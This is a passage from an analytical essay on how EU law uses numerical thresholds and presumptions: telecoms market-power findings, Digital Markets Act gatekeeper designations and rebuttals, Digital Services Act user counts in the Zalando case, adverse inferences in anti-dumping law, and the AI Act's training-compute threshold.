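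The regulator then repeats the whole procedure. Under the rules in force when the Commission issued its 2018 guidelines, a regulator had to notify new draft measures within three years of the previous ones for that market.

### High shares in Finland and shared power in France

According to the ERG, the Commission found that a Finnish operator lacked SMP although its market share was above 50 percent. Under the 1998 rule, a share of 25 percent would have pointed to designation. In two other Finnish reviews, of fixed telephone services for households and businesses, the Commission recommended looking at shares over several consecutive years, measured by both volume and revenue, to see how competition was developing.

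Regulators have had more trouble with markets in which a few operators hold power together. Two operators with 45 percent each would both have crossed the 1998 threshold. Under the dominance test, if neither is dominant alone, the regulator must show that they are likely to coordinate without an agreement. It has to establish that each can monitor the other and punish it for deviating, and that customers and competitors cannot disrupt the coordination. Germany's competition statute presumes dominance for a group with a large enough combined share, but the EU telecoms guidelines contain no such presumption.

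In *Review of the Significant Market Power (SMP) Guidelines*, a study for the Commission, Godlovitch, Stumpf and colleagues (2017) counted seven cases in which regulators had proposed a finding of joint SMP in a wholesale market. Only three survived review by the Commission and national courts. The Commission accepted the Irish regulator's finding about mobile operators in 2004, but a specialist Irish tribunal overturned it.

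In France, the Commission challenged a similar proposal about mobile operators in 2005, and a competition investigation later found that the operators had colluded. This looks like a false negative, although past collusion does not prove that the operators would have kept rivals off their networks in the years the regulator was assessing. The case does show how hard it can be to prove joint market power in advance, even where firms have coordinated.

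### Accuracy at the expense of speed

The dominance test probably reduced false positives. An operator with 26 percent of a competitive market no longer faces a full set of duties, and a regulator can remove duties when a market becomes competitive. The menu of duties also made the remaining false positives less burdensome, because a harmless operator might now only have to publish its prices.

The effect on false negatives is less clear. Godlovitch and colleagues found that markets with two operators of similar and stable size often had higher prices, slower upgrades and refusals to give rivals access, while markets where four or more operators had their own networks had better results. The 1998 threshold would have caught both operators in a two-operator market of this kind. However, it would also have caught operators in markets of three, where the study found more varied results. Some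 of the four failed proposals for joint SMP may also have deserved to fail.

The dominance test clearly takes more time and effort. A regulator that once calculated a firm's share of a predefined market area now has to define the market, assess how it would work without regulation, weigh more than a dozen criteria and justify each duty. The Commission's first list covered 18 markets, and the EU had 25 members from 2004, so one round could require up to 450 national analyses. In Kaplow's terms, legislators had replaced a rule with a standard, which takes more work each time somebody applies it.

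That expense was easier to justify in telecoms than it might be elsewhere, because networks last for decades, regulators already knew the main operators, and the old duties gave regulators some protection against delay. In a market that changes substantially within three years, the analysis may be out of date by the time the regulator finishes it.

### The Digital Networks Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act on 21 January 2026. It would replace the current telecoms directive with a regulation, so that the same rules apply directly in every member state (European Parliament, 2026).

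The proposal would keep the dominance test. Cullen International's *The DNA explained no major overhaul of SMP access rules* (2026) reports that regulators would still use the three criteria to decide whether a market needs advance regulation. The larger changes are to the duties, where regulators would have to start with lighter ones and move to more intrusive ones only if necessary. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), the default form of access would be a wholesale product with the same specifications across the EU, which regulators would have to consider before imposing national remedies. The proposal would also drop functional separation, under which an operator runs its network as a separate unit from its retail business.

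A standard product could save regulators some of the work of designing access for each country, although it may suit some national networks badly. It would not speed up the market analysis.

The proposal is not yet law. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Digital Networks Act* that ministers supported the proposal's aims in June 2026, but that several objected to centralising powers and asked for more time. By late October, Michał Kobosko, who leads the European Parliament's work on the proposal, had put forward his report. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, published on a technology industry group's blog, Stecher (2026) criticises the report for extending telecoms duties to new kinds of company.

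Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), published on 1 December, reports EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen's comments after a meeting of telecoms ministers. She said that the file had advanced but needed further intensive talks on radio spectrum, satellite services, the retirement of copper networks and governance. The ministers had agreed a common position only on a separate regulation for mobile satellite services. Virkkunen did not name the SMP regime among the points still in dispute.

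## Digital gatekeepers: size and user numbers in the Digital Markets Act

Telecoms regulators have to analyse a market before they can designate an operator in it. EU legislators wanted a faster process for digital platforms, so they returned to numerical thresholds. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) lets the European Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper based on its size and the number of people and businesses that use its service. The Commission does not have to define a market or calculate a market share, but the company may try to show that the figures misrepresent its position.

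A gatekeeper runs a service that businesses depend on to reach their customers, such as an app store or a search engine. Among other duties, it must not rank its own products above its rivals' products, and it must let users move their data elsewhere. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA, lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Together they have 23 designated services.

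### Three conditions and their figures

The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, online marketplaces, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. Article 3 sets three qualitative conditions for designating a firm as a gatekeeper, and a firm is presumed to meet each condition if it reaches the corresponding numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Figures that create the presumption |
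|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one, with the same service on offer in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
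| The company has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one soon | Both user figures reached in each of the last three financial years |

The size thresholds apply to the whole company, while the user thresholds apply to each service separately. Suppose a company worth 100 billion euros runs a messaging app with 60 million end users and 9,000 business users in the EU. The company is large enough and the app has enough end users, but it has too few business users, so the presumption does not apply.

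The figure of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. The three-year requirement has the same purpose as requiring a stable market share in competition law.

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate it as a gatekeeper. If the company withholds its data, the Commission may designate it based on the facts available. The duties begin six months after designation. The Commission can update the counting method, but only legislators can change the thresholds.

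### Counting users instead of defining a market

Markets are hard to define for digital platforms. The SSNIP test depends on a price increase, but most search engines and social networks charge their users nothing, so a 10 percent increase leaves the price at zero. Platforms also serve several groups, so an authority has to decide whether a social network's users and its advertisers belong to one market or two. Competition cases about platforms can take years. The Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and reached its decision in 2017.

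Legislators drew the boundaries in advance by listing the core platform services, much as they had done for telecoms in 1998. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission is to disregard any rebuttal based on market definition or on the efficiency of the company's conduct. This would have ruled out AKZO's argument that its peroxides did not form a single market.

The Commission still has to decide what counts as one service. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. On that view, the duties would have applied only to the iPhone version. The Commission treated Safari as a single browser because people use it for the same purpose on every device. With a less popular product, this choice could decide whether the duties apply at all. Three versions with 25 million users each would fall below the user threshold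 separately, but might exceed it together by reaching 50 million different people.

The DMA forbids companies from splitting up a service to stay below the thresholds, but they can still lower the user count by changing the service. In March 2024, Meta asked the European Commission to withdraw the designation of Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to one another. Meta had taken measures against businesses that sold there, and the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 business users remained in 2024. It withdrew the designation in April 2025. According to the Commission, this was the first time a service had left the list because it no longer met the thresholds. This kind of avoidance may do little harm, because businesses that have left a platform no longer depend on it.

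### ByteDance and the standard of rebuttal

A company that wants to rebut the presumption must send its arguments with its notification. They have to be "sufficiently substantiated", and the Commission may reject them at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments do call it into question, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. It has also accepted some rebuttals without an investigation.

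ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, was the first company to get a court ruling on this standard. According to the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T 1077 23* (2024), the Commission classified TikTok as a social network and found that it met the thresholds. The Commission rejected ByteDance's rebuttal and designated the company a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance sued, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case in July 2024.

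The Court requires a company to show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumptions are open to question, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven*, a legal analysis of the judgment. ByteDance challenged all three presumptions.

**Impact on the internal market.** ByteDance argued that it owed its market value mainly to its business in China and that its EU turnover was low. The Court accepted the Commission's answer that a high global value, combined with TikTok's many users in the EU, reflected ByteDance's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. The wording of the DMA supports this answer. Turnover and market value are alternative tests, so market value matters only when a company's EU turnover is below 7.5 billion euros. If low turnover were enough to rebut the presumption, the market value threshold would have almost no effect.

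ByteDance argued that TikTok was not an important gateway. ByteDance had no ecosystem of connected services like Google's or Apple's, and many TikTok users also used other social networks (multi-homing). ByteDance added that TikTok was smaller than its main rivals and that advertisers made little use of it. The Court noted that TikTok's users were unusually engaged, and that young people in particular spent more time on it than on other social networks.

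Multi-homing is the most serious of these objections, because a business that can reach the same person on Instagram needs TikTok less. But people can have accounts on several networks and still give most of their attention to one. To show that businesses could do without TikTok, ByteDance would have needed evidence that they could reach TikTok's users just as effectively elsewhere.

**Durability.** ByteDance described TikTok as a challenger with an insecure position, since Meta and YouTube had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts. The Court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since strengthened its position despite the new competition and had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court also found that ByteDance's market value and TikTok's user numbers had continued to rise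 and far exceeded the thresholds.

The Court found some errors in how the Commission handled the arguments, but none changed the result. ByteDance had to comply from March 2024, four months before the judgment, because a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the duties.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. According to *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, Wolters Kluwer's account of the hearing, the company argues that the General Court wrongly merged two tests in Article 3(5): one for companies seeking to show that they are exceptionally not gatekeepers, and another for companies whose arguments merely call the presumptions into question. Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, reports that ByteDance told the judges on 12 May 2026 that it had not needed to prove the presumption wrong outright. That hearing is the latest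 reported step in the appeal.

The dispute resembles the distinction between a burden of producing evidence and a burden of persuasion. ByteDance reads the Act as requiring a company to raise enough doubt to justify an investigation, in which the Commission would determine whether the doubt is well founded. The General Court's standard requires more from the company before anyone has questioned its rivals or customers. This makes designation faster, but a company whose best evidence is in its competitors' files may never get the investigation that would uncover it.

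### The rebuttals that succeeded

Despite the high standard of proof, 12 of the 15 rebuttals that the European Commission had received by April 2026 succeeded. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into the other five, according to a staff document it published with its review. All five investigations ended without a designation.

Alphabet and Microsoft won exemptions for their email services, Gmail and Outlook.com. Email runs on open standards, so a business can write to a Gmail user from any other provider. The Commission concluded that neither service, as currently set up, was an important gateway for businesses. Gmail may have far more than 45 million users, but the size of an email service is a poor measure of how much businesses need it.

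In September 2023 the Commission opened longer investigations into four other services: Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising business. Apple argued that iMessage was for private conversations and that European businesses seldom used it to reach customers. Microsoft argued mainly that its services were small compared with Google's. The Commission closed all four investigations in the companies' favour in February 2024. A fifth, into the social network X, ended in X's favour in October 2024.

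Microsoft's successful rebuttal for Bing brings something like market share back into the assessment. The DMA's preamble allows the Commission to consider a service's importance relative to the overall scale of services of its kind. Bing handles only a small percentage of European searches, whereas TikTok, whose rebuttal failed, had about half as many users as Facebook. The statutory category serves as the comparison group, so nobody has to run a SSNIP test. But the DMA does not say how small a service must be for a rebuttal to succeed, so a company with a fifth of the leader's users could not confidently predict the outcome.

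These cases also roughly indicate how accurate the thresholds are. By April 2026 the thresholds had led to 23 designations. These covered 22 services now on the list, which is all of them except Apple's iPadOS, and Facebook Marketplace, which was later removed. Another 12 services met the thresholds but were not designated because their companies rebutted the presumption. The presumption therefore failed for 12 of 35 services, or about a third.

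That is an estimate of the false positives only if the Commission judged each rebuttal correctly. Some respondents to its consultation disagreed and still wanted it to designate Gmail and iMessage. Some of the 20 or so services whose owners never submitted a rebuttal may also be false positives.

Designation is expensive for a harmless company, which strengthens the case for a right of rebuttal. The duties come largely as a package, as they did for telecoms operators before 2002, and companies that break them risk large fines. Apple has had to pay 500 million euros, Meta 200 million and Google 890 million, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech*.

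Gatekeepers and their trade associations complain that the rebuttal process is opaque and that the Commission applies the burden of proof inconsistently. The Commission replies that the thresholds are set correctly and that rebuttal corrects false positives. The Commission is assessing its own procedure, but 12 rebuttals have succeeded, so the right to rebut has practical value.

### Cloud computing: designation below the figures

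The DMA also lets the Commission designate a company qualitatively, but it must then investigate and show that the three conditions hold. The Commission considers the company's size and user numbers, network effects (whether a service becomes more valuable as more people use it), how hard it is for users to switch to a rival, and the company's other businesses.

Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, was the first case. The Commission treated it as a separate service from the iPhone's operating system, and it had slightly too few end users for the presumption to apply. But it had eleven times the required number of business users, and the Commission expected its number of end users to grow. The Commission designated iPadOS in April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months.

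The thresholds are harder to apply to cloud computing. Companies rent computing power and storage from providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to run their own websites and apps. In 2023 the major providers told the Commission that they did not meet the thresholds. Respondents to the Commission's consultation attributed this to the definitions of "business user" and "end user", which they considered a poor fit for the cloud. A provider can have a low user count even when many people depend on its services. For example, a bank that rents servers from Amazon may serve millions of people, but those people are the bank's customers and may not know that Amazon is involved.

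On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure and aimed to finish them within 12 months. It opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services, with a report due within 18 months.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should both be designated under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It found that they were the two largest cloud services in the EU and had led the market for many years. Their capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors. Customers appeared to face high switching costs, and the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers chose a cloud provider.

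This route can reach companies that are unlikely to count as dominant under competition law. AWS has about 30 percent of the European cloud market and Azure about 25 percent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, which cites Commission data. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 102, dominance is "generally unlikely" at either level. But to designate the two companies under the DMA, the Commission only has to show that each runs an important and entrenched gateway, and a market can have more than one.

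AWS replied that the European market was competitive and that European regulations overlapped. Microsoft objected that regulators were ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. That objection is relevant to whether regulators are treating companies consistently, since a company in third place may also lock in its customers, but it does not show that Azure's customers can leave easily.

No final decision had appeared by the end of November 2026, so the Commission had missed its 12-month target. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that the Commission was set to designate both services and would decide within weeks, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties were unlikely to apply before the middle of 2027, about a year and a half after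 the investigations began. TikTok's designation, by contrast, took at most 45 working days from a complete notification.

### Generative AI in the 2026 review

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month the DMA entered into force, and the list of core platform services has no category for generative AI. During the review, the Commission asked companies and the public whether to add one. Many respondents thought that enforcing the existing rules firmly would be enough. A large number wanted a new category for AI models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that included them. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and affiliated companies, argued that competition was strong and that intervention would be premature.

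The Commission decided in April 2026 that the DMA did not need amending. Some duties already cover AI when a gatekeeper builds it into a designated service, as Google has done with AI summaries in its search results. In January 2026 the Commission also opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do for its competitors. One covers access to Android features, including for rival AI services. The other covers Google's search data, which providers of AI chatbots with search functions might be able to obtain.

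A standalone chatbot is harder to fit into the DMA's categories. The European Commission plans to assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, a category legislators included with products like Amazon's Alexa in mind. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or by controlling physical devices. A chatbot that books a hotel room through another company's website seems to qualify, but one that only drafts letters probably does not, even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

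No company has yet notified a virtual assistant that meets the thresholds, possibly in part because of the three-year requirement. A chatbot that first reached both user figures in 2025 could not meet that requirement until the end of 2027, when the market might look quite different. Some respondents therefore asked for a shorter period. The Commission kept the three years, but it can designate a company on qualitative grounds without waiting. It can also impose a limited set of duties on a company that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, though it had not done so by the time of the review.

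The Commission could also investigate whether to propose AI services as a new category. It says it will first see what it learns from its current investigations. Meanwhile, it is using competition law where the DMA does not apply, for example against Meta's policy of excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp.

### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses numbers only to exclude smaller companies. A company can receive strategic market status, the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation, only if its turnover exceeds 25 billion pounds worldwide or 1 billion pounds in the UK. Meeting this threshold creates no presumption, so the regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), must still show that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in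 a particular digital activity. The CMA normally has nine months to do so, and then chooses duties suited to the company. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, where Google handled more than 90 percent of UK queries. The designation included Google's AI search summaries but not Gemini, its separate AI assistant. This approach should produce fewer false positives than the DMA's thresholds because the CMA examines market power in every case, but it requires a full investigation even when hardly anyone disputes a company's power.

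## What regulators assume when a firm withholds its data

A numerical threshold spares the authority a full investigation only if the authority can find out whether the firm meets it. Usually the firm holds the figure and outsiders have to estimate it. A firm just above the threshold therefore gains by withholding its data, unless the authority is allowed to decide without it.

Authorities can replace the missing data with an estimate from other sources or with the last figure they had. They can also draw an adverse inference, which means choosing the figure least favourable to the firm because it did not cooperate. The choice of method can determine whether the firm meets a threshold.

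### The 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services deal with illegal content and other risks to the public. It imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU. Once the European Commission designates such a service, its provider must assess the service's systemic risks every year and undergo independent audits.

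The figure matches the DMA's threshold for end users, but in the DSA it defines which online platforms count as very large. A company can dispute the count or whether its service is an online platform, but it cannot avoid designation by arguing that the service poses little risk. The DSA also does not require the service to have been that large for three years, as the DMA's presumption does.

Platforms had to publish their first count by 17 February 2023 and a new one at least every six months after that. They do not have to send it to the Commission unless officials ask for it, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). This non-binding guidance explains whom to count:

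- Anyone who sees content on the platform counts, even without an account or a purchase.
- Traders and advertisers count as well as consumers.
- A person who uses both a phone and a laptop should count once where possible, but the platform may not track people in order to find duplicates.
- A platform may leave out bots if it has the technical means to identify them.

The ban on tracking tends to push counts up, because somebody who browses on two devices without logging in is counted as two people. The period is also unclear, because the guidance refers to everyone who used the service at least once in the previous six months, whereas the threshold is a monthly average. A shop with 30 million visitors each month could have 50 million different visitors over six months.

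The Commission can set a common method in secondary legislation, but it had not done so by March 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

In November 2025 the European Commission nevertheless concluded that the threshold was well calibrated. Its *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) points out that the threshold had caught more services, and more kinds of service, than officials had predicted. This is good evidence that the threshold identifies large platforms, but it is weak evidence about whether platforms with 30 million users are safer.

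### Designation on other information

A company cannot block designation under the DSA by failing to publish its user count or to answer a request for figures. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, allows the Commission to rely on the published count, on figures it has requested, or on "any other information available". If the Commission relies on anything other than the published count, it must give the company 10 working days to comment. The Commission may designate the company even if it gets no reply, and the duties start four months after it notifies the company.

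The Commission can use this power even if the company has done nothing wrong. If officials doubt a published count, they can replace it with a better one.

Regulators have often not needed to assume anything. The first 19 designations, in April 2023, relied on the companies' own published figures. Amazon had stated only that its number of users was "higher than 45 million", and the Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later, according to the General Court's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). Once a company admits to being above a definitional threshold, the regulator doesn't need the exact number.

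By November 2025 the European Commission had made 25 designations and ended one. It designated Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace that opened in the EU only in April 2023, on the information available at the time. By October 2024, some months after the designation, Temu reported about 93.7 million monthly users. The designation looks correct, although Temu was growing quickly and may have had far fewer users when the Commission decided. The Commission does not explain what information it used or whether Temu had withheld any.

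### Zalando and the users it could not separate

The Berlin fashion retailer Zalando published its figures on time, but it had no direct count of the people who saw offers from other companies, which sell on its site through a "Partner Programme". Those people were the relevant users under the DSA. Zalando also sells its own stock, but that part of its business is not an online platform under the DSA, because Zalando itself provides the information about those products.

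About 83.3 million people used Zalando's whole site each month. Partners accounted for 37 percent of sales, so Zalando counted only 37 percent of those users and published a second figure of about 30.8 million, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) explains. The Commission rejected this method, used the full 83.3 million and designated Zalando in April 2023.

Zalando sued and lost in September 2025, for reasons set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). A user counts once exposed to information from a partner, even just a product's name or photograph. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, both offers appeared on one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or another specification. Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen partner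 information, so the General Court held that the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed.

Sales are a poor guide to exposure. If 37 percent of the items on the site come from partners and each visitor looks at *n* items chosen at random, the proportion of visitors who see at least one partner's item is 1 − 0.63^*n*.

| Items each visitor looks at | Proportion exposed | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|
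| 1 | 37% | 30.8 million |
| 2 | 60% | 50.2 million |
| 5 | 90% | 75.0 million |
| 10 | 99% | 82.5 million |

In this model, Zalando's figure is correct only if every visitor looks at just one item. If each looks at two, the count exceeds the threshold of 45 million. Real visitors do not browse at random, and someone who looks only at brands that Zalando stocks itself may never see a partner's offer. But about 46 percent of visitors would have to avoid partners' offers entirely to bring the count below the threshold. The Commission's assumption was probably false for some of the 83 million visitors, but it still correctly placed Zalando above the threshold.

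The judgment lets a company choose its method for counting users, but the method must be reliable and must not underestimate them, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), another law firm's analysis. Zalando could have counted only the people exposed to partners' offers if it had a reliable way to do so. The General Court did not accept that the lack of a common method made the law too uncertain, and it suggested that other companies were at fault if they counted badly.

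Zalando told Pinsent Masons that the lack of a common method leads to "incoherent, uneven application of the law". This complaint has some force, because two shops with identical traffic might publish different figures, and the one that counted more cautiously would come under the duties first. Zalando also argued that it checks its partners' products too carefully to pose a systemic risk. Under a presumptive threshold, that argument could have been a rebuttal. In this case, the judges considered it enough that marketplaces of this size can be used to sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population.

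Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Its six grounds include arguments that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026)). The latest reported step is the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2026), a paper about the case for a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 March 2026.

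The law firm Gouache agrees with part of Zalando's argument, commenting in *Presumption of exposure to third-party content* that the presumption partly reverses the burden of proof. That is hard to deny, since the Commission never showed that 45 million people had seen a partner's offer. But the reversal covers only one fact, which concerns Zalando's own website, so the proof proximity principle from competition law supports placing the burden on Zalando.

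### Stricter conditions in the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets regulators designate a company as a gatekeeper on the available facts only if the company fails to cooperate. The conditions depend on whether the company meets the thresholds.

A company that meets the thresholds has to notify the Commission. If it does not, the Commission can request the information and set a deadline. The Commission may designate the company on the information available only if the company also fails to supply everything relevant by that deadline. If the company answers late, the ordinary procedure applies again. A company that never notifies may also lose its best opportunity to submit a rebuttal.

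The Commission faces stricter conditions when it individually investigates a company that falls below the thresholds. The company must have failed "in a significant manner" to comply with the investigation. The Commission must then invite it to comply within a reasonable time and to submit observations. If the company still fails to comply, the Commission may designate it on the facts available.

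The extra steps make sense because the missing facts are harder to guess. Outsiders can estimate how many people use an app, for example by surveying phone owners. But below the thresholds, the Commission also has to judge whether the company is an important gateway with an entrenched position. That may depend on contracts, technical obstacles to switching and how customers have behaved, and much of the evidence may be in the company's files.

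The Commission can also fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for withholding information. A company might prefer to pay the fine and avoid the duties. If the Commission can designate the company without that information, withholding it no longer lets the company avoid them.

### Assuming that nothing has changed

An authority that regulated the firm in the past can reuse the last figure it had. This invents no new facts, but the authority still has to decide what has stayed the same since then.

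Suppose a telecoms regulator repeats a market review after three years and one operator does not reply to its data request. At the last review, that operator had 420,000 of 1 million lines, or 42 percent. Its rivals do reply, and their combined total has risen from 580,000 lines to 780,000.

- If the regulator carries forward the operator's share, the operator still has 42 percent. This implies that it has grown to about 565,000 lines.
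- If the regulator carries forward the number of lines, the market has 1.2 million lines and the operator's share is 35 percent.

Under the 2018 guidelines, dominance is unlikely at 35 percent but an open question at 42 percent. Both results rest on an assumption of "no change". To choose between them, the regulator needs to know why the rivals grew. If they mostly connected new homes, the operator has probably grown too, but if they took the operator's customers, even 35 percent is too high.

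Carrying old figures forward also gives firms an incentive to reply selectively. An operator that has lost customers benefits from sending its new figures, while one that has gained customers does better if the regulator keeps using the old ones. The operators that stay silent are therefore more likely to be those whose last known share understates their current share.

Carrying forward a firm's earlier figure suits markets that change slowly, such as telecoms, where last year's market share is usually a fair guide to this year's. It could fail badly in faster-changing markets, as Temu's rapid growth shows. The DSA requires platforms to update their user counts every six months, so a figure carried forward from the previous count would at least be recent.

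### Neutral facts and adverse inferences in trade law

Trade authorities have developed detailed rules on missing data because much of their evidence is abroad. An importing country may impose an extra duty on goods that a foreign company dumps, meaning that it exports them for less than their normal value, typically the price in its home market. The authority needs the exporter's prices and costs but cannot search the exporter's offices.

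Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets the investigating authority use the "facts available" if a company refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable period, or significantly impedes the investigation. Under an annex, authorities must take special care with information from secondary sources and should check it against independent sources where practicable. The annex also states that a company that does not cooperate may get a less favourable result than if it had.

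American law divides this into two steps. Under section 776 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the Department of Commerce fills a gap with other facts on the record, whatever caused the gap. It may choose facts adverse to the company only if the company failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability". Those facts may come from a previous review, so a carried-forward figure can also serve as an adverse inference. In *Nippon Steel v United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a company must do the maximum it is able to do, a standard that allows for mistakes but not for careless record-keeping.

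An example from the exporter's side shows the difference between the two steps. Suppose the cooperating exporters have dumping margins (the gap between the normal value and the export price) of 5 to 30 percent, averaging 12 percent. Another exporter, whose true margin is 20 percent, does not answer.

- If the authority makes the neutral assumption of 12 percent, the exporter pays 8 points less than it would have paid by answering.
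- If the authority makes the adverse assumption of 30 percent, the exporter pays 10 points more, so it would have done better to answer.

An exporter with a true margin of 8 percent would answer in either case. Under the neutral rule, only exporters with margins above 12 percent gain from silence, so an assumption of 12 percent will usually be too low for those that stay silent. Economists call this reasoning unravelling. It treats silence as evidence of bad news because firms with good news reveal it.

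The argument is even simpler for a user threshold of 45 million. A platform with 20 million users can avoid the duties by publishing that number, so it has no reason to withhold it if counting costs little. An authority that assumes a platform is above the threshold when it publishes no figure will then usually be right, and the assumption also deters platforms from withholding data. This adverse inference is unreliable if the platform cannot count its users, if counting would cost it more than the duties, or if it wants to keep the figure from its competitors.

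In *Zalando*, the Commission counted all of the platform's users as exposed to partners' offers, which was the highest figure compatible with the evidence. This resembles an adverse inference, but the Court relied on Zalando's inability to separate exposed users from the rest and did not find that it had hidden data. Under the American rule, the authority would first have had to show that Zalando could have kept better records. The authority might not have needed an adverse inference, since a neutral estimate based on how people browse would probably also have exceeded 45 million.

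### When an assumption is fair

A firm that could have produced the figure has little reason to complain if the authority assumes the worst. Zalando designed its own product pages and presumably knew which items its partners supplied, so it might have been able to record how many visitors saw at least one of those items. But to count each visitor only once, it might have had to recognise the same person across devices, and a platform is not allowed to track people for that purpose. When the law limits what data a firm may collect, a neutral estimate is fairer than one that assumes the worst.

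The margin of error matters mainly near the threshold. Suppose an outside estimate of a platform's users is accurate to within 20 percent. If the estimate is 90 million, the true number is between 72 and 108 million, well above the 45 million threshold. If the estimate is 50 million, the true number is between 40 and 60 million and could fall on either side. In the second case, the authority has good reason to ask for more data and to reserve the adverse inference for a firm that could answer and refuses. The DSA's 10 working days give a firm enough time to point out an obvious mistake but hardly enough to build a new counting system.

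An uncertain assumption is also easier to justify if the firm can correct it later, and the laws differ a good deal in how far they allow this.

| Rule | What must happen before the authority uses other facts | How the firm can correct the result |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Nothing, because other information is an ordinary source | Comment within 10 working days, or stay below 45 million for a year |
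| DMA, firm that meets the thresholds | The firm does not notify and does not fully answer a request | Answer late and return to the ordinary procedure, or ask for reconsideration |
| DMA, firm below the thresholds | A significant failure to comply continues after an invitation to comply | Submit observations, or ask for reconsideration |
| US anti-dumping law, adverse inference | The firm does not act to the best of its ability | Cooperate in a later annual review |

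A firm that later supplies its data fares best under the DMA, because the Commission may reconsider a designation at any time if it rested on incomplete or incorrect information. Under the DSA, a platform that develops a reliable way to count could presumably show that it has fewer than 45 million users, but it would remain subject to the duties for a year. Going to court is slower, as Zalando waited more than two years for its first judgment.

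A harmless firm cannot recover what it has spent on audits and risk assessments, even if the authority later corrects its mistake. But if the authority wrongly leaves out a dangerous firm, the people harmed in the meantime may have no remedy at all. This favours assuming the higher figure first where the possible harm is serious, the duties are fairly cheap to meet, and the firm can quickly prove the assumption wrong.

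## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations as a presumption of systemic risk

Training compute is much harder for outsiders to estimate than user numbers, because training takes place inside data centres and developers often keep the figure secret. The EU's AI Act nevertheless uses it as a presumptive threshold. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed extra safety duties on providers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market.

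A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that doesn't meet these criteria can still qualify, and one that does can fall outside the class. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is excluded because it performs a single narrow task. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

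### High-impact capabilities

Article 51 creates a higher tier of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. In Salop's terms, Fact A is the training compute and Fact B is the capabilities. Legislators care about Fact B because they associate it with systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread through the many products built on one model.

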